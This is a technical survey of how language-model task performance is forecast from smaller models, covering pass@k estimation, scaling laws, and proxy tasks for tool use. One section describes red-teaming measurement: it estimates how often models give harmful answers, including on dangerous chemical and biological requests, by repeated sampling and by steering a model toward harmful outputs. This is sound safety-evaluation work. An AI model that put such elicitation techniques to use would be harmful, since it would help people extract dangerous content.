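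For the same reason, Hu and colleagues restrict PassUntil to tasks where guessing almost never works. On a four-choice test, it would take about 19 million answers just to make the standard error as small as a 1-in-10,000 improvement in accuracy.

The sampling method also has to stay fixed, because p depends on both the model and its settings. One important setting is temperature, which controls how often the model picks less probable tokens. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 was best for pass@100, where variety helps. A forecaster who measures small models at one temperature and the large model at another is comparing different quantities. The formulas above also assume that each attempt starts afresh, so they don't apply if the model sees error messages from its last attempt.

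### Predicting many tries from a few

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, tried to reduce the sampling needed by predicting pass@k for a k much larger than the number of samples per problem. Researchers usually plot the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues object that the points on the line aren't independent, because they all come from the same samples, and that the extended line often predicts pass rates above 100%.

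Their own method estimates how difficulty varies across the test. It assumes that the problems' success rates follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. They choose the α and β that best explain the number of passes on each problem. The prediction is then the average of 1 − (1−p)^k over the fitted curve, which works out as

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β+k)/B(α, β)

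where B is the beta function, a standard function in statistics.

They also changed the sampling so that each new sample goes to the problem with the fewest passes so far, with ties going to the one with the fewest tries. At high k, almost every problem with a reasonable success rate gets solved, so the result depends on the hardest ones. PassUntil also concentrates on hard problems, because it stops early on easy ones.

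Kazdan and colleagues tested this on existing records of 10,000 tries per problem, covering competition programming, competition maths and attempts to get models to produce harmful text. They used an average of 1 to 100 samples per problem to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000. Their predictions were the most accurate across models and datasets, and for some models the mean squared error was less than a tenth that of the other methods. They couldn't determine how much of the gain on real data came from the new way of allocating samples.

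In a simulation with 64 problems and only 256 samples, the method's typical error for pass@1,000 was about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 17 for an earlier method that also used a beta distribution. But the simulated success rates followed a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which is a type of beta distribution, so the test favoured methods that assume one.

Singh and Singh (2026) show how much depends on that assumption in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*. They prove that n samples per problem don't in general determine pass@k for any k above n, even with an unlimited number of problems, because very different mixtures of hard and nearly impossible problems can produce the same pass counts. For one Llama model on competition maths, 16 samples per problem were consistent with anything from 0.003% to 7.6% of problems remaining unsolved after 1,000 tries. The measured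 figure was 3.1%. With 64 samples per problem, the range narrowed to between 3.1% and 3.2%, though this leaves out the uncertainty from having a limited number of problems.

Singh and Singh also fitted a beta distribution to results on school maths problems, with 64 samples for each. One problem had a success rate of 13 in 10,000, and all the others were above 20%. The fit predicted that 0.001% of problems would stay unsolved after 1,000 tries, but the true figure was about 0.2%. This is an excellent forecast of the test score, but it underestimates the share of unsolved problems by a factor of about 200. They gave every problem the same number of samples, so this isn't a test of Kazdan and colleagues' full method.

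These predictions are about how the same model will do with more tries. They can reduce the compute needed to measure a small model, but they give no direct information about how a larger one will perform.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from the extremes

A developer may also want to know whether a model that behaves well on 1,000 test requests will misbehave somewhere in the next 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the probability that each request produces the unwanted behaviour. Most of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so they use only the ten highest. They convert each probability p to a score,

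ψ = −log(−log p)

and fit a straight line between ψ and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least that high. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst request in a much larger set. The choice of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a probability of about 0.00005, so −log p is 10, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of about 0.0003, so −log p is 8. Each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −log p by 0.8. Going from 100 to 100,000 requests takes three tenfold increases, so the forecast −log p for the worst request is 10 × 0.8³ ≈ 5.1, which is a probability of about 0.006.

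In the main experiment, a Claude model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 powers of ten for a baseline that fitted a log-normal curve to all the requests. The baseline underestimated the probability in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the new method, which matters because underestimates give false reassurance.

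Most of these tests used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other wordings. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests and counted those containing a key word. The average error for the worst request fell to 0.17 powers of ten, probably partly because 100 samples only reveal fairly high probabilities, which leave less room for error on this scale. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would succeed more than half the time.

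A line through ten points depends heavily on which requests happen to be in the test. The method also assumes that later requests resemble the test requests, but people trying to misuse a model will change their approach when it fails.

Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to measure each probability with fewer samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built such a method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by how much less probable it is under the original. If the altered model gives harmful answers 20% of the time, and each is 2,000 times less probable under the original, the original's rate is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. They could estimate rates of this size with about 500 samples.

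Angell and colleagues also sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, compared with 1.6% when it answered once, always choosing the most probable token. Another language model judged the answers, so checker errors are again a problem. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would produce a figure of 63% even if every answer were harmless. The figure for Olmo-3-7B was 18%, so the judge must make this mistake less often than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

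Importance sampling could in principle measure a rare ability too, but it needs a second model that succeeds more often and can produce the same answers. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model. It uses the model's internal activity to identify partial answers that look likely to end in the rare event, and repeatedly shifts sampling towards them. The experiments covered safety-related behaviour, where such a guide exists. When a small model almost never solves a task, there may be few successes from which to learn which partial answers are promising.

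## Fitting small models and predicting a larger one

Forecasters need a formula to extend success rates from several small models to a larger one. A straight line works badly because a rate can stay near zero over most of the range and can never pass 100%. Hu and colleagues use a curve they call the task scaling law, which they derive from the loss scaling law.

### From a loss law to a task law

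Putting the loss scaling law into p = exp(−loss) gives the probability of the i-th token of a correct answer:

pᵢ = exp(−cᵢN^(−αᵢ) − L₀ᵢ)

N is the number of parameters, and each token has its own c, α and L₀. Hu and colleagues write PU for the success rate that PassUntil estimates. They get from pᵢ to PU with four assumptions:

- Each token of the answer follows the loss law by itself. This is a stronger claim than the loss law, which describes an average over a great deal of text.
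- One way of writing the correct answer is far more probable than all the others, so the success rate is roughly the product of that answer's token probabilities.
- A strong enough model would be almost certain of every token, so each L₀ᵢ is close to zero.
- Every token improves at the same rate, so one α serves for all of them.

Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. If c is the sum of the cᵢ, the result is

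PU = exp(−cN^(−α))

Taking logarithms twice turns this into

log(−log PU) = log c − α log N

A plot of log(−log PU) against log N should therefore be a straight line with slope −α. A larger c means a harder question, and a larger α means faster improvement as models grow.

The assumptions are reasonable for a short answer with one correct wording, but doubtful for a program, because no model can reliably predict whether the next variable will be called "total" or "result". The line also bends if tokens improve at different rates. The derivation is a good reason to try the formula, but experiments are needed to show whether it works.

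### A worked forecast

Suppose a model with 0.1 billion parameters succeeds 0.01% of the time and one with 1 billion succeeds 1% of the time. With natural logarithms, −log PU falls from 9.21 to 4.61, so it halves when the model grows tenfold. That makes α equal to log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. The law predicts that −log PU will halve again with each further tenfold increase:

| Parameters | −log PU | Success rate |
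|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1 billion (measured) | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10 billion (forecast) | 2.30 | 10% |
| 100 billion (forecast) | 1.15 | 32% |

Halving −log PU means taking the square root of the success rate, so a rate of 0.01% becomes 1%, then 10%, then 32%. On a test of 100 questions with one try at each, these models would get about 0, 1, 10 and 32 right. On an ordinary plot of those scores, the ability would seem to appear somewhere above 1 billion parameters, although the same formula describes all four models.

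Small measurement errors can change the forecast a lot. If the billion-parameter model really succeeds 2% of the time, the forecast for 10 billion parameters rises from 10% to 19%. The upward bias of PassUntil with r = 1 also raises the forecast. If every question has the success rates in this example, the estimates will average about 0.09% and 4.7%, and the forecast becomes 26%.

### Hu and colleagues' forecasts

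Hu and colleagues trained two series of models, each with six small models of 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and a target model of 2.4 billion. They trained the first series only on code and the second on a mixture of code and general text. They kept the models' proportions similar and gave each one 20 training tokens per parameter. Before forecasting performance on any task, they checked that the final training losses followed the loss scaling law.

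They then made one set of forecasts by averaging the success rates over a whole test and fitting a single line. They made another by fitting a separate curve to each question and averaging the predictions.

Separate curves help because questions differ so much in difficulty. On one easy HumanEval problem, the success rate in the first series rose from 0.4% in the smallest model to 35% at 0.2 billion parameters and 80% at 1.5 billion. On a hard one, the three smallest models never succeeded. An average of such curves doesn't follow the task scaling law even if every question does. Suppose two questions have the same α as in the worked example, but one has c = 0.5 and the other c = 8 when N is in billions. A line fitted to their average at 0.1 and 1 billion parameters predicts 43% at 10 billion, but the true average is 40%. The prediction is too high because nearly all the early improvement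 comes from the easy question, which then has little room left to improve.

Hard questions often had too few successes to fit a curve to their success rates. For these, Hu and colleagues measured the loss on a reference answer, extrapolated it to the target model, and converted the predicted loss to a success rate using the relationship they had found on easier questions.

These are the forecasts for the 2.4-billion-parameter models, with relative errors in brackets:

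| Test and series | Measured rate | One curve per test | One curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% (+9.3%) | 5.987% (−0.05%) |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.279% | 5.191% (+21%) | 4.402% (+2.9%) |
| Date questions, mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% (+9.0%) | 0.352% (+1.7%) |
| Films from emojis, mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% (−8.7%) | 0.311% (+19%) |

The paper's abstract reports the lowest of the four errors, 0.05%. That figure is partly luck, since sampling the target model again would probably change the measured rate by more than that. The average error was about 6% with a curve for each question and 12% with a curve for each test. On the emoji task, which had only 41 questions, fitting a curve for each question did worse than fitting one for the whole test.

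These are good results, but the forecasts extrapolated over only a small increase in compute. By the 6 × parameters × tokens rule, training the target took 7.2 × 10²⁰ operations, only 2.5 times as many as the largest small model. The six small models together took 58% as much compute as the target. The experiment supports the formula over this short range, but a developer would want a forecast that takes much less compute. Hu and colleagues also say they can't predict every task, and on some tasks the curve departed from the law.

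### The two GPT-4 forecasts

OpenAI had published forecasts across much larger gaps in scale earlier in 2023. The GPT-4 report contains two, one of loss and one of task performance, which later papers sometimes conflate. For example, Hu and colleagues credit OpenAI with predicting task performance from less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, but that figure applies to the loss forecast.

| | Loss forecast | Programming forecast |
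|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI predicted | Final loss on its own internal code | Average log pass rate on groups of HumanEval problems |
| Most compute used by any small model | 1/10,000 of GPT-4's | 1/1,000 of GPT-4's |
| Formula | L = aC^b + c | −(average log pass rate) = αC^(−k) |

C is compute, and the other letters are constants that OpenAI fitted to the small models. OpenAI made the loss forecast shortly after training began, without using any partial results, and it was very accurate. The internal code wasn't in the training data, so GPT-4 could not have memorised it.

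The programming formula has the same shape as the task scaling law, with compute in place of parameters. But OpenAI took the logarithm of each problem's pass rate before averaging, while the single line Hu and colleagues fitted for a whole test uses the logarithm of the average pass rate. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 0.5% of the time. Its average pass rate is about 25%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a pass rate of 5%. A user can't tell from a forecast of the average logarithm what share of problems the model will solve.

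The advantage of averaging logarithms, as OpenAI does, is that the average follows the task scaling law exactly if every problem follows it with the same exponent, however much the problems differ in difficulty. But the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so one problem that a small model never solves makes that model's average minus infinity. This is why OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model solved at least once.

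OpenAI also warned that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale, and that some abilities remained hard to predict. Its example was Hindsight Neglect, a task on which larger models did worse until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI didn't disclose GPT-4's size or training compute, so outsiders can't repeat either forecast.

Researchers have continued to group problems by difficulty since GPT-4. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) cluster questions this way because mixing different scaling patterns makes the overall score hard to predict.

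### Going through loss

Much of the work published in 2024 split the forecast into two steps, first predicting the larger model's loss and then predicting its accuracy from that loss. Loss improves from the start of training, so even models that are still guessing on the task provide data for the first step. The second step can use models from outside the series, or checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training.

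The second step requires models with the same loss to have about the same accuracy, as Du and colleagues found for their three model sizes. When they plotted accuracy against compute instead, the three sizes followed different curves on most tasks.

An early version, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), predicted the average error over many tasks with the formula

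error = ε − k·exp(−γL)

where L is the loss on ordinary web text and ε, k and γ are fitted constants. Averaging over tasks makes the forecast easier, but it can't show which tasks the larger model will be good at.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast its 405-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC Challenge. Meta trained small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² operations and used the most efficient model size at each compute budget. It then fitted a straight line to predict the log-likelihood of the correct answers from compute, and an S-shaped curve to predict accuracy from that log-likelihood. The forecast was slightly too low.

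The 405-billion-parameter model used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 3,800 times as many as the largest of these small models. However, Meta fitted the S-shaped curve partly to its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small ones, so the second step extrapolated much less far than the first. A developer without a previous generation of large models couldn't copy this method. Meta also shows the result for only one test.

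Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*, relied on checkpoints instead. They trained 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters to predict the performance of models with 7 and 13 billion, which used about 5 and 10 times the compute of the largest of the 12. On most of their tests, only three of the 12 did better than guessing, too few to fit a good curve from compute to accuracy. Their method, FLP, fits a curve from compute to loss using all 12 finished models. It then fits a straight line from loss to accuracy using every suitable checkpoint that scored at least five points above chance.

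On six tests, including HumanEval and a set of trivia questions, FLP's relative errors were within 5% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 10% for the larger one. A curve fitted directly from compute to accuracy matched the small models better but predicted the large ones worse. It was not a very strong baseline, because it was a plain power law, which rises without limit. FLP has a similar problem at the low end, where its straight line predicts scores below chance for weak models, and it can't be used to predict when an ability will first appear.

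### Model ladders

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, give the most detailed account of what makes a two-step forecast succeed or fail. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, using four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of training text for each size. They used the ladder to predict the performance of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger models combined.

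MMLU shows how the steps fit together. The first formula predicts the loss on the correct answers, measured in bits per byte of text:

L = 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24 + 0.45

D is the number of training tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter target this gives a loss of about 0.75. The second formula converts loss to accuracy:

accuracy = 1 − 0.74/(1 + exp(−4.83(L − 0.62)))

The result is about 51%, whereas the model scored about 49%. The forecast with unrounded constants was within 0.6 points of that score. Rounding the exponents to two decimal places is enough to shift the forecast by about two points.

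The errors varied widely between tests:

| Test | Error for 7 billion (points) | Error for 13 billion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag (ending a short story) | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Social IQa (social situations) | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC Easy | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC Challenge | 10.4 | 11.1 |

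Forecasters can partly anticipate which tests will be hard to forecast. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much their largest ladder model's loss on each test varied over its last ten checkpoints. For the 7-billion-parameter target, the correlation between this variation and the error of the accuracy forecast was 0.82. MMLU and HellaSwag were among the least noisy tests, possibly because they have more than 10,000 questions each, compared with 500 for OpenBookQA.

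They also tried a loss that accounts for the wrong choices. It improved the second step on average, but the complete forecast got much worse on MMLU, where the relative error for the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 1.3% to 18%. The new loss varied so little between weak and strong models that a small error in predicting it became a large error in accuracy. On PIQA, for instance, a drop from 0.69 to 0.65 separated random guessing from 83% accuracy. A score closely tied to accuracy is therefore not much use if the forecaster can't extrapolate it precisely.

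Reducing the ladder's compute from 3.2% to 0.1% of the compute used for the 7-billion-parameter target also made predictions less accurate, raising the relative error on MMLU to about 12%. Adding larger models to the ladder generally improved predictions more than training the existing ones for longer.

All of these forecasts used a format in which the model scores the full text of each choice. In the more familiar format, where the model sees all the choices and picks a letter, models with fewer than several billion parameters do no better than chance, so the ladder gave no usable signal. Bhagia and colleagues could predict MMLU accuracy in this format to within half a point, but only by using checkpoints from the first half of the 7-billion-parameter target's own training and the first quarter of the larger target's. By then the developer has already spent much of the money the forecast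 was meant to save. The ability had also already appeared in those checkpoints, so the result doesn't show that a new ability can be forecast before it appears.

### Going straight from compute to accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that the intermediate loss is unnecessary. They fit

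−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy and C is compute. The formula has the same shape as the task scaling law, but they chose it because it fits a range of tests, and they don't derive it from token probabilities. On multiple-choice tests they first remove the part of the score that guessing would earn:

Q′ = (Q − Q_random)/(1 − Q_random)

A model that scores 40% on a four-choice test, where guessing earns 25%, has a Q′ of 0.15/0.75, or 20%.

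They fitted the law to models that used between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ operations, and predicted models that used up to 6.7 times more. Over 12 tests, the average error was 2.0 points. The largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. In a comparison with two-step methods, the direct law had an average relative error of 2.0%, against 6.4% and 6.7% for the two-step versions. (The direct law's relative error averaged 4.7% over the 12 tests, so the comparison may cover an easier selection.)

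The two-step curves often fitted the small models well but predicted the large ones poorly. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. An error in the predicted loss passes into the second formula, which can enlarge it.

Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite. When they merged their two formulas into one, the forecast got worse on half of the tests, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted curve didn't depend on model size at all. The number of runs probably explains most of the disagreement. Bhagia and colleagues fitted seven constants to 16 finished models, and the merged formula couldn't use checkpoints. Krajewski and colleagues fitted only two constants to results from 48 training budgets. FLP's direct curve also had only two constants, but on most tests just three models scored above chance.

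Chen, Huang and colleagues raise another objection to direct fits, which is that compute alone doesn't determine performance. Two models can use the same compute with very different sizes and amounts of text. Krajewski and colleagues avoid this by keeping the number of tokens per parameter fixed, usually at 20. When it varies, they use

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

and the average error on held-out models was 1.8 points. These included every model with 160 tokens per parameter, a ratio that the fit had not seen.

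The direct law still needs small models that can do the task. Krajewski and colleagues dropped every run that scored less than five points above chance, and found that forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed between tasks. The law also depends on the training data. Models trained on web text alone stayed at chance on programming and maths. The researchers give average errors but no calibrated ranges for individual forecasts, and they warn that post-training can change a model's accuracy.

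### Generated answers to maths problems

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* compares three formulas for problems where the model has to write out an answer. The experiments used Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of competition problems. All three formulas predict −log(pass@k):

- from compute: E₀ + C₀/C^α
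- from parameters and tokens: E₀ + N₀/N^β + D₀/D^γ
- from the likelihood of reference solutions: E₀ + K₀(−log G)^κ, where G is the average probability that the model gives to those solutions

The constants differ between formulas and change with k. Unlike Hu and colleagues' law, each formula includes a constant E₀ that does not shrink with scale, so the predicted pass rate cannot exceed exp(−E₀). On GSM8K with a single try, E₀ was about 2 in the compute formula, which limits the pass rate to 14%, and 3.87 in the formula with parameters and tokens, which limits it to 2%.

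Neither number can be a limit on language models in general, since OpenAI had already reported 92% for GPT-4, whose training data included some of GSM8K's training problems. The numbers may reflect limits of Pythia and its training text, but two formulas that fit the same models and give ceilings that differ sevenfold are a poor guide to very large models. With 100 tries per problem, the compute formula's E₀ on GSM8K falls to about zero, but on MATH it was still 0.45 with 10,000 tries.

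The study tested the formulas by repeatedly fitting them to models trained with less compute and predicting the one trained with the most. All three did about equally well. With one or 100 tries, the compute formula's error levelled off at about 10% of −log(pass@k) once the models used for fitting were large enough. An error of that size is much more serious when successes are rare. If the true pass rate is 2%, the forecast would be 1.4% or 3.0%, whereas if it is 50%, the forecast would be 47% or 54%.

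The formula based on reference solutions had the most stable constants on GSM8K. They barely changed even when the study fitted them to models with about a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. On MATH, its exponent was stable only over a factor of about 100 in compute. Even with stable constants, the formula provides only the second step of a two-step forecast. The first step is to predict the likelihood of the reference solutions under the larger model, which is unknown until someone trains it.

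The study also shows when compute is a safe measure of scale. If developers always divide compute between parameters and tokens in the best way, the formula with parameters and tokens reduces to the compute formula, with

α = 1/(1/β + 1/γ)

If β and γ are both 0.4, α is 0.2. A model that departs far from the best division does worse than the compute formula predicts. For example, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 trained on about 28 times the compute-optimal amount of text. When Bhagia and colleagues used compute alone to predict its loss on MMLU, their error rose from 1.3% to 4.3%.

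### Choosing a route

The best method depends mostly on what the small models can already do and how many of them the forecaster can afford.

If a program can check the answers and small models succeed occasionally, repeated sampling with the task scaling law is the most direct option. Fitting each question separately is worthwhile when questions differ widely in difficulty and there are enough successes to fit. The sampling can take a lot of compute, which is one of Chen, Huang and colleagues' objections to the method.

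If dozens of small models already score clearly above chance, predicting accuracy directly from compute is simpler than predicting it through loss and, on the most recent evidence, more accurate. Forecasters with only a few small models should probably predict loss from compute and then accuracy from loss, because checkpoints can supply the data for the second step. Both methods should treat parameters and tokens separately if the large model's ratio of tokens to parameters will differ from that of the small models.

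None of these methods works on its own when every small model scores at chance on a multiple-choice test, or when none of 100,000 generated answers passes. Forecasters can still extrapolate loss, but the small models' results don't show how to convert it to success on the task. Meta had older, larger models to help with that conversion, and Bhagia and colleagues had checkpoints from the target model. A forecaster with neither needs evidence other than the small models' scores on the target task.

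## Choosing proxy tasks for an ability small models lack

If every small model fails at the target task, a forecaster can test the models on an easier proxy task. Models that do well on the proxy must also tend to do well on the target, and small models' scores on the proxy must reflect more than luck.

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Predictable Emergent Abilities of LLMs*, built a forecasting method around these two conditions. They set out to forecast tool use, the ability to call outside programs such as a search engine, which they measured with the T-Eval benchmark. Tool use requires a model to combine following instructions, planning, looking things up and checking the results, which early-stage models can't yet do.

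### Which tasks go with tool use

Larger models can already use tools, and many of their test scores are public. Zhang and colleagues took 42 candidate tasks and 17 pairs of models. Each pair consisted of a base model, which has had only pretraining, and the chat model its developer post-trained from it. In the version of the method that worked best, they compared the base models' scores on each candidate task with the chat models' scores on T-Eval.

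They first put the scores on a common scale. If sᵢⱼ is the score of model i on task j, the first step is

pᵢⱼ = (sᵢⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ

where μⱼ and σⱼ are the mean and standard deviation of the task's scores over all models. The second step does the same for each model, using its own mean and standard deviation over all tasks. Without the second step almost any task would look related to tool use, because strong models beat weak ones at nearly everything. With it, a high correlation means that models with a particular strength in the candidate task tend to have a particular strength in tool use too.

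Of the three common correlation measures, they chose Kendall's rank correlation. It looks at every pair of models and checks whether two tasks put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders)/all pairs

Seventeen models make 136 pairs. If the two tasks agree on 102 of them and disagree on 34, τ is 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues chose Kendall's correlation for its stability. They repeatedly drew a random subset of the models, listed the ten tasks that correlated best with T-Eval, and compared that list with the top ten for the full set of models. Over 15 draws of ten models each, the two lists shared an average of 6.4 tasks with Kendall's correlation, 6.1 with Spearman's and 5.6 with Pearson's. Ten tasks picked at random would share 2.4. The overlap is well above chance, but about four of the ten tasks still change depending on which models are sampled.

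The tasks that correlate most strongly with tool use are mostly tests of reasoning and problem-solving. A follow-up paper, *Predicting Emergent Tool Use in LLMs Before It Emerges* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), lists HumanEval and the maths problems of GSM8K among them. Neither is a good proxy, because scores on them are unstable early in training. This problem affects the whole approach, since the more closely a task resembles the target ability, the more likely small models are to fail at it too.

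Zhang and colleagues chose six multiple-choice tasks, five of them in Chinese. C3 tests reading comprehension and CHID tests idioms. CMNLI, OCNLI and RTE test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and CMMLU consists of exam questions.

### Which scores are more than noise

For the second condition, they trained two groups of models with 1.8 billion parameters. Three models read the same 30 billion tokens of web text in different random orders. The other five each read 100 billion tokens from a different source, which was Wikipedia, books, code or one of two web collections. The robustness score of task j is

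Rⱼ = σ²_d/σ²_r

where σ²_d is the variance of the scores across the five data sources and σ²_r is the variance across the three random orders. If R is high, a difference between two models on this task probably comes from their training data.

The two scores then combine into a weight for each proxy. In the notation of the 2026 paper, with C for the correlation with the target,

wⱼ = Cⱼ f(Rⱼ) / Σ Cᵢ f(Rᵢ)

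The function f maps R to a value between 0 and 1, for example with the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−R)). A model's composite score is Σ wⱼgⱼ, where gⱼ is its score on proxy j.

The 2024 paper lists the scores of all eight small models, so anyone can recompute the variances. Several of the published ones don't follow from the scores:

| Task | σ²_r, published | σ²_r, recomputed | σ²_d, published | σ²_d, recomputed | R, published | R, recomputed |
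|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 51.97 | 54.70 | 57.2 | 60 |
| CMNLI | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.18 | 27.08 | 2.9 | 67 |
| OCNLI | 8.23 | 1.41 | 7.20 | 43.57 | 0.9 | 31 |
| CHID | 11.27 | 1.89 | 577.55 | 95.20 | 51.4 | 50 |
| RTE | 1.71 | 1.79 | 8.37 | 11.77 | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| CMMLU | 0.04 | 0.04 | 3.49 | 0.40 | 10.8 | 10.8 |

CHID's published variance of 577.55 is impossible, because five scores between 48 and 72 cannot have a variance above 173. The 2026 paper corrects the CMMLU variance to 0.39 and repeats the others.

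The errors matter most for CMNLI and OCNLI, which are the two least robust tasks under the published ratios but the first and fourth most robust under the recomputed ones. With a plain sigmoid, the published ratios multiply OCNLI's weight by 0.71 and CMNLI's by 0.95, and barely change the rest. The recomputed ratios give every task a factor above 0.998, so the robustness test has practically no effect and the weights depend almost entirely on the correlations.

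Even the corrected ratios come from very few models. With groups of five and three, chance alone would produce a ratio above 19 about one time in 20, so it isn't clear that RTE and CMMLU scores respond to training data at all. The groups were also trained on different amounts of text, and noise after 30 billion tokens may not match noise after 100 billion.

A high ratio also doesn't show that a task's scores rise with more useful data. One of the five models had the worst score on C3 (26.4%) and the best on OCNLI (46.1%). Both tasks separate the data sources well, but their rankings conflict, so at most one can correctly predict which source better prepares a model for tool use.

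### Ranking five training runs

Zhang and colleagues tested the weighted proxies on five training runs. Three used 500 billion tokens each but selected text differently. One kept text with low perplexity (text that a model predicts with low loss), one applied strict quality filters, and one added more varied sources to the filtered text. The other two runs used 3.6 trillion tokens each. In one of these, the researchers annealed the model, gradually reducing the size of its training updates to zero over the last trillion tokens. They then fine-tuned all five models and tested them on T-Eval.

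| Run | Training tokens | T-Eval score | Composite proxy score | Training perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annealed | 3.6 trillion | 23.86 | 47.91 | 3.57 |
| Not annealed | 3.6 trillion | 22.76 | 47.69 | 3.48 |
| Filtered text | 0.5 trillion | 17.43 | 45.40 | 3.98 |
| Varied text | 0.5 trillion | 17.02 | 45.57 | 4.03 |
| Low-perplexity text | 0.5 trillion | 15.47 | 45.01 | 3.55 |

Ranking the five runs by the proxies put one of the ten pairs in the wrong order (the filtered and varied runs), while ranking them by perplexity put four in the wrong order. Only five of the 120 possible orderings of five runs have at most one pair reversed, so a random ordering would do as well as the proxies about 4% of the time.

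That figure overstates how well the method works. Six of the ten pairs compare a run on 3.6 trillion tokens with one on 500 billion, and almost any score that rises with training would order those correctly. A forecaster who already knows that the two long runs will rank highest has 12 possible orderings left, and four of those reverse at most one pair. Zhang and colleagues also tried two other ways of combining base and chat models, which reversed two and four pairs, so the headline result is the best of three.

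Perplexity is a weak baseline here because three of its four errors involve the run trained on low-perplexity text. That run has a low training perplexity only because its text is easy to predict.

The composite scores are also close, with the two long runs differing by 0.22 points and the filtered and varied runs by 0.17. Four of the six proxies are near chance in all five runs. CMNLI scores are between 32.5% and 33.6% with three answer options, CMMLU scores are within a point of 25% with four, and RTE and OCNLI scores are within a few points of chance. On RTE, the long run without annealing scored 4.3 points higher than the other long run, a difference of 12 questions out of 277. Guessing on 277 questions has a standard error of 3 points. With a plain average of the six proxies, this difference would decide the order of the two long runs, and two pairs would be reversed instead of one.

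Correcting the variances would probably leave the count at one. The two long runs have the same OCNLI score and nearly the same CMNLI score, so giving those tasks more weight wouldn't change which run ranks higher. But it would widen the gap on the pair that the proxies got wrong, because the varied run is five points ahead of the filtered one on OCNLI.

These weren't early forecasts either. The 2026 paper shows that the two long runs were scored on the proxy tasks at the end of pretraining, and that the other three models were both scored and fine-tuned at 500 billion tokens. The experiment therefore tested whether a finished base model's proxy scores indicate how well it will use tools after fine-tuning.

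### A larger test

The 2026 paper is a better experiment. It crosses three ways of selecting text with two training schedules, with and without annealing, for models of 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. Each run used 3.6 trillion tokens, and Zhang and colleagues tested the proxies at four points along the way. They also added a second target, CIBench, which tests how well models use a program that runs code. Six runs make 15 pairs at each size, and the proxies reversed this many:

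| Tokens when tested | 1.8 billion, T-Eval | 1.8 billion, CIBench | 7 billion, T-Eval | 7 billion, CIBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2.4 trillion | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3.2 trillion | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3.6 trillion | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

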